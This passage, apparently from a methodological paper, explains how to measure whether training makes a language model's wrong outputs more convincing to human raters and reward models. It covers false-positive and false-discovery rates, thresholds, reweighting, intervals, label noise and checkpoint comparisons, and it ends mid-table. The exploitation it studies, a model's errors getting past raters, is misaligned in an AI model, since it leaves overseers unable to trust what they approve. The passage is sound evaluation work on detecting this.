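Explanations raised agreement with correct replies by 11 percentage points and with wrong ones by 4.6, though the smaller rise could be due to chance in a sample of this size. The false-positive rate alone would suggest that explanations made wrong replies more persuasive, but they seem to have made people more willing to agree in general. Sources were more useful because they raised agreement with correct replies and lowered it with wrong ones. Without explanations or sources, participants agreed with wrong replies more often than with correct ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants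 answered correctly.

A rater's overall accuracy doesn't distinguish approving wrong answers from rejecting correct ones. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) want verifiers to accept most correct solutions and few wrong ones, and checking this requires the acceptance rate for each kind. For their human raters, who had 45 seconds to check each solution to a school mathematics problem, they reported average accuracy. It fell when training rewarded the model only for correct final answers. The raters may have approved more wrong solutions, but they may also have rejected more correct ones, which is plausible because the solutions had become hard to follow.

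No formula removes the effect of leniency in every case. Agrawal and colleagues list approval rates for process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Qwen-PRM-7B approved 95% of correct steps (t) and 69% of wrong ones (f), while GenPRM-7B approved 52% and 26%. Youden's index, t − f, rates them equally, at 26 percentage points each. GenPRM-7B is better by the ratio f/t (0.50 against 0.73), but Qwen-PRM-7B is better by d′ (1.2 against 0.7). Each measure rests on a different assumption about how the two rates would change if the verifier became stricter. Reporting t and f separately lets readers see what any such summary leaves out.

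### Nineteen reward models at equal leniency

Researchers can adjust a reward model's leniency directly by setting the score above which an answer counts as approved. Iyengar used this to test whether a stronger model's wrong answers are really harder to detect. The test used the scores that 19 reward models gave to MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

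With one fixed threshold for both language models, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of the 19 reward models. If each result were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in 1,000. When Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each language model's correct answers passed, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about what coin tosses would give.

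The reward models had given the stronger model higher scores for right and wrong answers alike, so the fixed threshold was more lenient towards it. Similarly, in the imaginary rater's table, tightening the lenient rater's criterion until the true-positive rate drops from 95% to 90% also returns the false-positive rate from 44% to 30%. If wrong outputs have instead become more convincing, the true-positive rate is already 90%, so no tightening is needed and the false-positive rate stays at 44%. Iyengar found that stronger models did have higher false-positive rates with unit tests, which have no threshold to reset.

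For human raters, the experiment shows that a higher false-positive rate at a later checkpoint is not enough to conclude that wrong answers in particular have become more convincing. All the later checkpoint's outputs, right or wrong, may look better. Researchers can check by comparing the true-positive rates and, if these differ, comparing the false-positive rates at a cut-off where the true-positive rates match. This second comparison requires confidence ratings rather than yes-or-no verdicts, and the match may only be rough. Wen and colleagues, for example, recorded confidence on a five-level scale and counted anything above 50% as approval, so a researcher could move the cut-off only in coarse steps.

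The experiment does not show that human raters' false-positive rates rise only through leniency. People who check a program or an argument look for particular flaws, and training could remove those flaws from wrong outputs without making correct outputs more appealing. Iyengar also compared two models of different sizes on one set of problems, not two checkpoints of a model in training, so the result cannot show what happens when a model trains against the scorer. The figure of 9 out of 19 reflects only the direction of each difference, so a few reward models could still have been much easier for the stronger model to fool.

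The higher false-positive rate still matters, because anyone who kept the original threshold would have accepted more of the stronger model's wrong answers. A general rise in approval still counts as rater exploitation if training causes it, but the remedy depends on which outputs look better. If all of them do, a stricter threshold can restore the old false-positive rate without pushing approval of correct outputs below its old level. If only the wrong outputs look better, a stricter threshold makes raters reject correct outputs they used to approve, so developers would have to change the training or give raters better ways to find errors.

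## Sampling outputs and computing both rates

Choices about labels, sampling and scoring can change both rates even if the raters' judgement stays the same. Researchers should make most of these choices before any rater sees an output, so that the results can't influence them.

### Fixing the gold label and the cut-off

The gold label comes first, because it determines which outputs are wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in automatic verifiers and note that researchers must choose what "correct" means. For example, a right answer reached through faulty reasoning is wrong only if the reasoning matters as well as the answer.

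Researchers next decide what counts as approval. Many studies let raters answer "unsure" or state how confident they are. Wen and colleagues required confidence above 50%, so "unsure" did not count as approval. Suppose the imaginary rater was unsure about 90 of the 400 outputs in the rejected row of the original table, 30 of them correct and 60 wrong. Researchers could treat those 90 verdicts in four ways.

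| "Unsure" counts as | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | False-discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not approved | 450 / 500 = 90% | 150 / 500 = 30% | 150 / 600 = 25% |
| Approved | 480 / 500 = 96% | 210 / 500 = 42% | 210 / 690 = 30% |
| Nothing (left out) | 450 / 470 = 96% | 150 / 440 = 34% | 150 / 600 = 25% |
| A mistake | 450 / 500 = 90% | 210 / 500 = 42% | 210 / 660 = 32% |

Counting "unsure" as not approved makes sense if an unsure reviewer would hold the output back. The last row counts each "unsure" as an error, a rule that *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends for unclear scans so that the test doesn't look better than it is. The same article advises against leaving unclear cases out and prefers a table with a third row for them, which lets readers apply whichever rule they like.

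Leaving out unsure verdicts is especially risky when comparing checkpoints, because training can change how often raters are unsure. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a question-answering model only for correct answers, its explanations were generally unconvincing and led raters to choose "unsure". Payment can also affect how often raters choose it. To discourage "unsure", the researchers paid their programming raters $2 for that verdict and either $4 or $2 for a verdict with 75% confidence, so guessing never paid less than admitting doubt.

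An unsure verdict is different from a missing one. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* separates results that fall between positive and negative, which still carry information, from results that nobody recorded or could interpret. A rater who studies a program and remains unsure has still given a verdict. If a web page crash prevents a rater from giving one, researchers can leave out that case as long as the crash had nothing to do with the output, but they should report how many cases they left out.

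### Drawing the outputs and collecting verdicts

In a natural sample, researchers draw outputs at random, so the share of wrong ones matches the model's error rate apart from chance. In a balanced sample, they gold-label a large batch first and then draw equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs from it. Researchers can compute all the rates directly from a natural sample, but it contains few wrong outputs if the model is accurate. If a model is 95% accurate, a natural sample of 250 outputs includes only about 12 or 13 wrong ones, whereas a balanced sample of 250 includes 125.

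Finding those 125 wrong outputs requires gold-labelling about 2,500. Balanced sampling therefore saves raters' time but not labelling work, so it suits tasks such as programming, where unit tests can label thousands of outputs with little effort.

Some researchers write the wrong outputs themselves. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could spot errors planted in the output of an AI judge of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If every verdict except disagreement counts as approval, the false-positive rate is 56% and the true-positive rate is 90%. The false-discovery rate depends on the share of outputs that are planted errors. It would be 17% if a quarter of the outputs were planted errors and 3% if one in twenty were. The 56% applies only to planted errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than the errors the judge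 makes itself.

After sampling, researchers should remove anything that identifies the checkpoint, shuffle the outputs from all checkpoints together and assign them to raters at random. Wen and colleagues also made sure that no rater saw the same question twice, since someone who has already worked through a problem may judge a second answer to it more accurately.

Mixing the checkpoints also gives raters the same overall share of errors whichever checkpoint they are judging. People in visual search tasks miss more targets when targets are rare. If raters do the same with errors, those who see a balanced sample may catch a larger share of errors than they would in ordinary work. Feedback strengthened the effect of rarity in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, so researchers should avoid telling raters after each verdict whether they were right.

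Researchers must also decide whether to measure the verdicts of individual raters or of a panel. If three people with the imaginary rater's error rates judged each output independently and the majority decided, the panel would approve 22% of wrong outputs instead of 30%. Similarly, Ying, Maguire and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data*, note that an eye test's error rates change when doctors count patients instead of eyes.

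### Reweighting a balanced sample

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, but a study deliberately samples 500 correct outputs and 500 wrong ones. The imaginary rater approves 450 of the correct outputs and 150 of the wrong ones, which gives a raw false-discovery rate of 25%. Among the model's ordinary outputs, the rate would be 7.7%. Ying and colleagues similarly warn that precision measured in medical studies that recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people does not apply to ordinary patients.

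To correct the figure, researchers weight each group by its share of the model's ordinary outputs divided by its share of the sample. Correct outputs get a weight of 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6, and wrong ones get 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4.

| | In the sample | Approved | Weight | Reweighted approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 500 | 450 | 1.6 | 720 |
| Wrong outputs | 500 | 150 | 0.4 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | | 780 |

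The reweighted false-discovery rate is 60 / 780, or 7.7%. The approval rate and the evaluation error rate need the same weights. Wen and colleagues balanced most of their sample and reweighted their figures for all outputs in this way.

The false-positive rate can be computed without weights because every wrong output would have the same weight. Multiplying both the 150 approvals and the 500 wrong outputs by 0.4 gives 60 / 200, which is still 30%. This works only if researchers sample at random from all the model's wrong outputs. If two thirds of a model's errors are obvious, and the rater approves 10% of those and 70% of the subtle ones, the true false-positive rate is 30%. A sample with equal numbers of obvious and subtle errors would give 40%. Counting each obvious error twice would correct the estimate to 30%.

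More generally, each output's weight should be proportional to one divided by its chance of selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use this rule at the image-sharing company Pinterest to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its policies. Because such content can be rare, they sample more heavily from items that a risk model scores highly, then use the weights to correct for the uneven sampling. They use the risk score to choose items to check, not to label them. Researchers could likewise use a verifier to find likely errors for raters, as long as every output had some chance of selection and they recorded that chance.

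Reweighting also requires the model's accuracy on ordinary outputs. The gold-labelled batch supplies it if the batch was itself a random draw. If gold labels are too expensive for a whole batch, researchers can run a verifier on it and correct the approval rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Lee and colleagues recommend for this purpose:

c = (A − f) / (t − f)

If a verifier with the imaginary rater's error rates approved 78% of a batch, the batch's implied accuracy would be (0.78 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 80%. Dividing by t − f magnifies errors, so here a one-point error in the approval rate becomes a 1.7-point error in the accuracy. Fiedler shows that errors in the verifier's assumed rates grow in the same way.

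### Intervals and the number of wrong outputs

Each rate needs an interval to show how much it might vary by chance. The usual 95% margin for a proportion p based on n verdicts is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the false-positive rate, n is the number of wrong outputs, not the size of the whole sample. The next table gives the margins for the imaginary rater and a natural sample of 250 outputs.

| Accuracy | Wrong outputs | False-positive rate | False-discovery rate |
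|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 125 | 30% ± 8 points | 25% ± 7 points |
| 80% | 50 | 30% ± 13 points | 7.7% ± 3.7 points |
| 95% | 12 or 13 | 30% ± 25 points | 1.7% ± 1.7 points |

When 95% of outputs are correct, the sample can hardly distinguish a rater who catches nearly every error from one who misses half. Narrowing the false-positive rate's margin of error to 8 points would take a natural sample of about 2,500 outputs. The false-discovery rate's margin is small in percentage points but as large as the rate itself, so this estimate is imprecise too.

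The usual formula is also unreliable for small counts. If a rater approved none of 13 wrong outputs, it would give a margin of zero, as though the true rate were certainly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on simulated evaluations with known answers. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for k approvals among n outputs is

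(k + 1.92) / (n + 3.84) ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96) / (n + 3.84)

The Wilson interval runs from 13% to 58% when raters approve 4 of 13 wrong outputs, and from 0% to 23% when they approve none. Ying and colleagues suggest switching to a method like this when n × p × (1 − p) is below 5. For a false-positive rate of 30%, that means fewer than 24 wrong outputs.

A reweighted false-discovery rate needs its own formula, because the 780 reweighted approvals are not 780 real verdicts. van Zaane, Vergouwe and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of approaches to estimate confidence intervals of post-test probabilities*, warn that treating reweighted cases as observed ones makes intervals too narrow. Ying and colleagues give a formula for the logarithm of the odds. In terms of raters, its variance is

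(1 − t) / (t × n₁) + (1 − f) / (f × n₀)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong outputs that the raters judged. With 125 of each, the variance is 0.0009 + 0.0187, or about 0.0196. Its square root is 0.14, and 1.96 × 0.14 is 0.27, so the odds could be higher or lower by a factor of about 1.32. At 80% accuracy, this gives an interval from 6.0% to 9.9% around the 7.7%. That is about half as wide as the interval from a natural sample of the same size, although the formula treats the 80% as exact. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the wrong outputs, so even with equal numbers of each, more wrong outputs would help far more than more correct ones.

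The alternative is a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the rate for each. It did best of the six methods that van Zaane and colleagues compared, using medical samples that averaged about 140 patients or more. Bowyer and colleagues found bootstrap intervals too narrow, but they tested samples of 3 to 100 questions. A bootstrap is therefore a reasonable choice for hundreds of verdicts but a poor one for a few dozen.

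### Repeated raters and repeated questions

All these intervals assume that verdicts are independent, but in rater studies they usually aren't. A lenient rater approves more outputs throughout, and outputs for the same question may share a flaw that is easy or hard to see. In *EduPanel*, experts could revise their own scores after seeing the AI judge's output. They did so in 17% of 960 ratings of correct outputs, but all the revisions concerned 19% of the 80 outputs. The 960 ratings therefore contain much less information than ratings of 960 different outputs would.

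Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adjusts for this with clustered standard errors, where a cluster is a group of related results. A standard error is the margin before multiplying by 1.96. The adjustment adds a term for each pair of results in the same cluster, and the term is positive when both are above average or both below. If each rater judges m wrong outputs and any two verdicts by one rater have a correlation of ρ, the adjustment multiplies the ordinary standard error by

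√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose ten raters divide 125 wrong outputs equally, and the correlation is 0.1. The multiplier is √(1 + 11.5 × 0.1), or 1.47, so the margin of 8 points becomes almost 12.

Cluster size makes a large difference to how much clustering increases uncertainty. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, it added only 10%. In Ying and colleagues' study, each cluster was one infant's two eyes, and clustering widened the interval for a test's true-positive rate from 22.4 to 23.9 points.

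A cluster bootstrap makes the same adjustment for any of the rates:

1. Draw raters at random with replacement until there are as many as in the study, and keep all the verdicts of each one drawn.
2. Calculate the true-positive, false-positive and false-discovery rates from those verdicts, with weights if the sample was balanced.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results for each rate.

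If questions also repeat, drawing only raters ignores the similarity between outputs for the same question. A statistical model with a separate effect for each rater and each question can account for both sources of similarity. It is also safer when there are few clusters, since Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors still gave overly narrow intervals in small samples. Whichever method they use, researchers should store one row per verdict, with the rater, question, checkpoint and gold label, because nobody can reconstruct the clusters from totals. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for clustered and paired intervals, also works from a table of individual items.

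### When the gold labels are wrong

More data narrows an interval but doesn't correct wrong gold labels. Suppose a random 2% of correct outputs are labeled as wrong and a random 2% of wrong outputs are labeled as correct. The table shows what researchers would measure for the imaginary rater per 1,000 outputs.

| Accuracy | Labelled wrong | Of these, really correct | Measured false-positive rate (true rate 30%) | Measured false-discovery rate | True false-discovery rate |
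|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 31% | 26% | 25% |
| 80% | 212 | 16 | 35% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| 95% | 68 | 19 | 47% | 3.7% | 1.7% |

At 95% accuracy there are 950 correct outputs, so flipping 2% of their labels adds 19 to the outputs labelled wrong, alongside 49 that really are wrong. The rater approves about 17 of the 19 and 15 of the 49, which makes 32 of 68, or 47%. If m is the share of outputs labelled wrong that are really correct, the measured false-positive rate is

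(1 − m) × f + m × t

As the model improves, m grows and the measured rate moves from f towards t. The labels alone could therefore make a better model look more deceptive. For example, a study could report that raters approved 31% of wrong answers from a checkpoint with 50% accuracy and 47% from one with 95% accuracy, even though the raters and the real persuasiveness of the wrong answers had not changed.

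*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in simulated medical data. When 10% of patients had a disease and the labels wrongly marked 10% of healthy patients as sick, a perfect diagnostic model appeared to detect only 53% of cases. Similarly, if a model were 90% accurate and 10% of its correct outputs were mislabeled as wrong, a rater who made no mistakes would appear to approve 47% of its wrong outputs.

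Real labels often contain more errors than the 2% in the example. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong references affect 11% of solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and about 20% of labels in PRM800K, a set of judgements on steps in mathematical solutions. They also cite an audit in which 38.5% of about 226,000 answers that an automatic checker had rejected were correct. If those rejections were used as gold labels, the imaginary rater's false-positive rate would appear to be 53%.

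Researchers who know the flip rate e can correct for it:

f = (approved outputs labelled wrong − e × all approved outputs) / (outputs labelled wrong − e × all outputs)

At 95% accuracy, this gives (31.8 − 17.4) / (68 − 20), or 30%. The correction is sensitive to the assumed flip rate because it subtracts large parts of both the numerator and the denominator. If the labels had a 3% flip rate but researchers assumed 2%, the corrected figure would be 40%.

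The formula also assumes that label errors are independent of the rater's judgement. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) describes how a medical test and the reference standard can tend to make the same mistakes. This could easily happen with programs, since an error subtle enough to pass every unit test may also get past a rater. In the extreme case, the rater would reject all 19 correct outputs labelled wrong and approve the one wrong output labelled correct. The measured false-positive rate at 95% accuracy would then be 14 of 68, or 21%, below the true rate instead of far above it.

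Checking the labels is safer than correcting for their errors. If experts re-examined all 68 outputs labelled wrong and removed the 19 correct ones, the rater would have approved about 15 of the remaining 49, or 30%. The experts should do this without seeing the rater's verdicts. If they rechecked only the outputs on which the rater and the label disagreed, they would miss the cases where both were mistaken, and the rater would look slightly better than they are. A smaller check of the outputs labelled correct would show whether many of them are actually wrong.

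### Pooled rates and averages over questions

If a model answers each question many times, there are two ways to summarise the verdicts. A pooled rate is calculated from all the outputs together, while a per-question average is the mean of the rates for each question. The two can differ widely, as in this example with 100 outputs for each of two questions.

| | Correct outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | False-positive rate | False-discovery rate |
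|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 81 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 5 / 86 = 6% |
| Hard question | 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 10% | 9 / 18 = 50% |
| Pooled | 90 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 14% | 14 / 104 = 13% |
| Average of the two questions | | | 30% | 28% |

The pooled false-positive rate, which is the share of all wrong outputs that the rater approved, is 14% because the hard question supplies 90 of the 100 wrong outputs and the rater catches most of those. The average of the two questions' rates counts both questions equally, so it describes how well the rater does on a typical question.

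The formula linking the two rates works for the pooled figures. With an accuracy of 50%, a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 14%, it gives 0.07 / 0.52, or 13%. It fails for the averages, which have the same accuracy and true-positive rate but a false-positive rate of 30%, like the imaginary rater in the original table. The formula then gives 25%, but the actual average false-discovery rate is 28%.

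The formula fails on averages because it multiplies the false-positive rate by the share of wrong outputs to get wrong approvals as a share of all outputs. With the averages, this gives 30% × 50%, or 15%, but the rater wrongly approved only 14 of 200 outputs, or 7%. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two quantities are uncorrelated, and here the false-positive rate is highest on the question with the fewest wrong outputs. The false-discovery rate is also a ratio, and an average of ratios generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

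A drawback of pooling is that when a model improves unevenly, the false-positive rate can change even if the rate for each question doesn't. Suppose a later checkpoint is right on 90 of its 100 attempts at the hard question, and the rater still approves 10% of wrong answers to it. The rater now approves 6 of 20 wrong outputs across both questions. The pooled false-positive rate has risen from 14% to 30%, while the average of the two questions' rates is still 30%.

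A question with no wrong outputs has no false-positive rate, and one with no approvals has no false-discovery rate, so averages of the two rates across questions may cover different sets of questions. Averaging also gives a question with one wrong output as much weight as a question with 90, which makes the average less precise. With only one output per question, the average false-positive rate equals the pooled rate, because each question with a wrong output contributes either 0% or 100%.

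## Comparing checkpoints without exaggerating or hiding exploitation

A change in the false-discovery rate between two checkpoints may come from a change in the model's accuracy, the raters' behaviour or both. Researchers who look at that rate alone can report exploitation that did not happen or miss exploitation that did. Comparing the false-positive rate for one checkpoint with the false-discovery rate for the other can also mislead them.

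### Three misleading comparisons

Suppose the imaginary rater first judges a checkpoint whose accuracy is 50%. The table shows two possible results for a later checkpoint. Each column covers 1,000 outputs.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint: false alarm | Later checkpoint: hidden exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Correct outputs approved | 450 of 500 | 180 of 200 | 720 of 800 |
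| Wrong outputs approved | 150 of 500 | 240 of 800 | 120 of 200 |
| All approvals | 600 | 420 | 840 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| False-discovery rate | 25% | 57% | 14% |

In the false alarm, the researchers tested the later checkpoint on harder prompts, so its accuracy fell to 20%. The rater still approved 30% of wrong outputs and 90% of correct ones, but the false-discovery rate rose from 25% to 57% because fewer outputs were correct. This is a real problem for anyone who relies on approvals, since most approved outputs are now wrong. But the increase doesn't show that the model learned to fool its raters, so changing the training reward to make wrong answers less persuasive would be the wrong response.

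Harder prompts may also affect the raters. Zhou and colleagues sorted problems by how often a range of language models solved them, and found that verifiers recognised correct answers less often as the problems got harder, while the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% to the hardest quarter. If human raters behave similarly, the true-positive rate in the false-alarm example might drop from 90% to, say, 70%. The rater would then approve 140 correct outputs and 240 wrong ones, and the false-discovery rate would be 63%, even though no wrong output had become more convincing.

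In the hidden exploitation case, training made the model more accurate and its remaining mistakes more convincing. The share of wrong outputs the rater approves doubled from 30% to 60%, yet the false-discovery rate fell from 25% to 14%. Two other measures also fail to show the problem. Wrong approvals fell from 150 to 120 per 1,000 outputs, and the evaluation error rate stayed at 20% because 30 more wrong rejections offset the 30 fewer wrong approvals. If the rater had kept approving 30% of wrong outputs, the false-discovery rate would have been 7.7%, so the actual rate is nearly double what better accuracy alone would have produced.

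The third error is to mix the two rates. These are the four ways to pair figures from the hidden exploitation:

| Rate for the earlier checkpoint | Rate for the later checkpoint | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | False-positive rate | 30% to 60% |
| False-discovery rate | False-discovery rate | 25% to 14% |
| False-discovery rate | False-positive rate | 25% to 60% |
| False-positive rate | False-discovery rate | 30% to 14% |

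The last two rows mix the two rates, so neither measures a change. Going from 25% to 60% exaggerates the exploitation, and going from 30% to 14% makes it look as if the rater has become twice as hard to fool. Mixing the rates can also create a trend when the rater hasn't changed. In the false alarm, comparing the earlier false-positive rate with the later false-discovery rate gives a rise from 30% to 57%.

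### When the two rates move in opposite directions

The odds form of the false-discovery rate shows when this can happen. Write c₁, t₁ and f₁ for the earlier checkpoint's accuracy, true-positive rate and false-positive rate, and c₂, t₂ and f₂ for the later one's. The false-discovery rate falls whenever the odds that an approved output is wrong fall, which means

(1 − c₂)/c₂ × f₂/t₂ < (1 − c₁)/c₁ × f₁/t₁

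Moving the accuracies to one side and the raters' rates to the other gives

(f₂/f₁) / (t₂/t₁) < [c₂/(1 − c₂)] / [c₁/(1 − c₁)]

The right-hand side is the factor by which the odds of a correct output have grown. If the true-positive rate has not changed, the left-hand side is just the factor by which the false-positive rate has grown. The false-positive rate therefore rises while the false-discovery rate falls if

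1 < f₂/f₁ < growth in the odds of a correct output

In the example of hidden exploitation, the odds of a correct output rose from 1 to 4, while the false-positive rate only doubled. The next table starts from the same earlier checkpoint and shows how high the false-positive rate could go before the false-discovery rate exceeded 25%, if the true-positive rate stayed at 90%.

| Later accuracy | Growth in the odds of a correct output | False-positive rate that keeps the false-discovery rate at 25% |
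|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.22 times | 37% |
| 60% | 1.5 times | 45% |
| 70% | 2.33 times | 70% |
| 80% | 4 times | None, since it would have to be 120% |

If accuracy rises by only five percentage points, the false-positive rate can rise from 30% to 36% without increasing the false-discovery rate. Once accuracy reaches about 77%, no amount of exploitation could raise the false-discovery rate above its starting value.

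The false-discovery rate can also rise while the false-positive rate falls. If accuracy fell from 50% to 20% while better tools helped the rater cut the false-positive rate from 30% to 15%, the rater would approve 180 correct outputs and 120 wrong ones. The false-discovery rate would rise to 40% even though the rater had become half as likely to approve a wrong output.

### Splitting the change into parts

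Researchers can split a change in the false-discovery rate into a part due to accuracy and a part due to the raters, but in percentage points the size of each part depends on which change they calculate first. In the hidden-exploitation case, if accuracy changes first, the false-discovery rate drops from 25% to 7.7%, and doubling the false-positive rate then adds 6.6 points. If the false-positive rate changes first, the false-discovery rate rises from 25% to 40%, so the same doubling adds 15 points.

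Logarithms avoid the problem because they turn the factors in the odds form into terms that add up:

change in log odds of a wrong approval = change in log((1 − c)/c) + log(f₂/f₁) − log(t₂/t₁)

The three terms are an accuracy part, a false-positive part and a true-positive part. The logarithms can use any base. With base 2, each +1 is a doubling of the odds and each −1 is a halving. Statistical software usually uses natural logarithms, where a doubling is 0.69.

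| | Accuracy part | False-positive part | True-positive part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| False alarm, with a true-positive rate of 70% | +2 | 0 | +0.36 | +2.36 |
| Hidden exploitation | −2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

In the hidden-exploitation case, better accuracy divided the odds that an approved answer was wrong by four, while the higher false-positive rate doubled them. Together, the changes halved the odds from 1:3 (150 wrong approvals to 450 correct ones) to 1:6 (120 to 720). On a log2 scale, the higher false-positive rate contributes +1 regardless of which change is applied first.

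The true-positive part has a minus sign because approving more correct outputs lowers the share of approvals that are wrong. This part is often small. A rise in the true-positive rate from 90% to 100% contributes only −0.15, whereas a false-positive rate of 30% can more than triple. A large fall in the true-positive rate has a larger effect, as the middle row shows.

The split needs an interval as much as the rates do. If verdicts are independent, the variance of the natural logarithm of f₂/f₁ is approximately

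(1 − f₁)/(f₁ × n₁) + (1 − f₂)/(f₂ × n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of wrong outputs at the two checkpoints. With 500 and 200 wrong outputs, the 95% interval for the doubling runs from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 2.4. Repeated raters or questions would widen it. The split also breaks down if raters approve no wrong outputs at one of the checkpoints, because zero has no logarithm. It is better to give the counts in that case than to add a small number to make the formula work.

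The false-positive part does not show whether wrong outputs became more convincing or raters became more lenient.

### The standardised false-discovery rate

Many readers will find a percentage easier to use than a change in log odds. The standardised false-discovery rate supplies one by recomputing the false-discovery rate at the same reference accuracy, c₀, for every checkpoint:

standardised false-discovery rate = (1 − c₀)f / (c₀t + (1 − c₀)f)

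At a reference accuracy of 50%, this simplifies to f / (t + f). In the hidden-exploitation example, the standardised rate rises from 0.3 / 1.2, or 25%, at the earlier checkpoint to 0.6 / 1.5, or 40%, at the later one. Before standardisation, the rate appeared to improve from 25% to 14%. In the false-alarm example, the standardised rate is 25% at both checkpoints, so the apparent deterioration disappears.

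Siblini, Frry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, proposed the same adjustment for precision. One of their examples is a fraud detector. The share of transactions that are fraudulent can vary greatly from day to day, so the detector's precision varies even if the detector works exactly as before. Their calibrated precision fixes the share of positive cases at a reference value π₀:

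calibrated precision = TP / (TP + k × FP), where k = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and π is the actual share of positive cases, which for raters is the model's accuracy. The standardised false-discovery rate is one minus the calibrated precision. At the later checkpoint in the hidden-exploitation example, k is (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.2), or 4. Each wrong approval therefore counts four times, so the calibrated precision is 720 / (720 + 480), or 60%, and the standardised false-discovery rate is 40%.

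An older method reaches the same figure by randomly discarding 600 of the 800 correct outputs, which leaves 200 correct and 200 wrong. The rater would have approved about 180 of the remaining correct outputs and exactly 120 of the wrong ones, so about 40% of the approvals would be wrong. The result depends on which outputs are discarded, so researchers have to average it over many random draws. Siblini and colleagues compared this method with their formula on credit card data in which 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent, and the two gave very similar values.

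#### Choosing the reference accuracy

The reference accuracy affects how large a change looks, as the hidden exploitation shows:

| Reference accuracy | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 57% | 73% | 16 points |
| 50% | 25% | 40% | 15 points |
| 80% | 7.7% | 14% | 6.6 points |
| 95% | 1.7% | 3.4% | 1.7 points |

The odds of a wrong approval double in every row, but a researcher could choose 50% to make the result look dramatic or 95% to make it look reassuring. Researchers should therefore choose the percentage, like the cut-off for approval, before they see the results.

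The choice of reference accuracy doesn't change the order of two checkpoints. At any value between 0% and 100%, the standardised rate rises if f/t rises and falls if f/t falls. Siblini and colleagues' warning that the reference value can change which classifier looks best applies to scores that combine precision with another measure, such as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses a version of F1 with a fixed reference share of positive cases. At a reference accuracy of 50%, this calibrated F1 is 0.82 for the imaginary rater and 0.71 for a stricter rater who approves 60% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. At 20%, the stricter rater is slightly ahead, with 0.60 against 0.58.

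Siblini and colleagues suggest several reference values, depending on the purpose. To compare groups, they use the average share of positive cases across them, which would be 65% for these two checkpoints. A company monitoring a system could use that system's historical average, and a supplier and a client could agree on a value in advance. Someone preparing to deploy a system could use the lowest share they expect, which gives a worst case.

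For a series of checkpoints, the earliest one's accuracy is a convenient reference because its standardised rate then equals its observed rate. A reference of 50% makes it easier to compare separate studies. To show what users would experience, the reference should be close to the accuracy they will get. Researchers should always report the observed rate as well. In the hidden exploitation example, users of the later checkpoint will find that 14% of approved outputs are wrong, while the standardised rate of 40% describes a hypothetical model.

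The standardised rate also has limits as a measure of exploitation. It depends on the true-positive rate, so if the rater in the false alarm approved only 70% of correct outputs, the standardised rate would rise from 25% to 30% with no change in the share of wrong outputs approved. It adjusts for the direct effect of having fewer wrong outputs, but it doesn't account for changes in the kind of mistakes they contain, because it assumes that t and f would stay the same at the reference accuracy. That is doubtful if better models make subtler mistakes. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well language models check individual steps in mathematical solutions, adds to Zhou and colleagues' evidence on this. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 acted as verifiers, each identified errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the other two.

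### Using only questions that both checkpoints get wrong

Another approach is to compare the checkpoints only on questions that both answer incorrectly. This keeps the set of questions the same, so the false-positive rate cannot rise simply because the later checkpoint has stopped making mistakes on questions where errors are easy to spot.

Suppose the two checkpoints in the hidden-exploitation example each answer the same 1,000 questions once. Both are wrong on 180 questions, only the earlier checkpoint is wrong on another 320, and only the later one is wrong on another 20. The table gives two explanations for the same overall totals.

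| Wrong outputs approved | Remaining questions are harder to check | Wrong outputs are more convincing |
|---|---|---|
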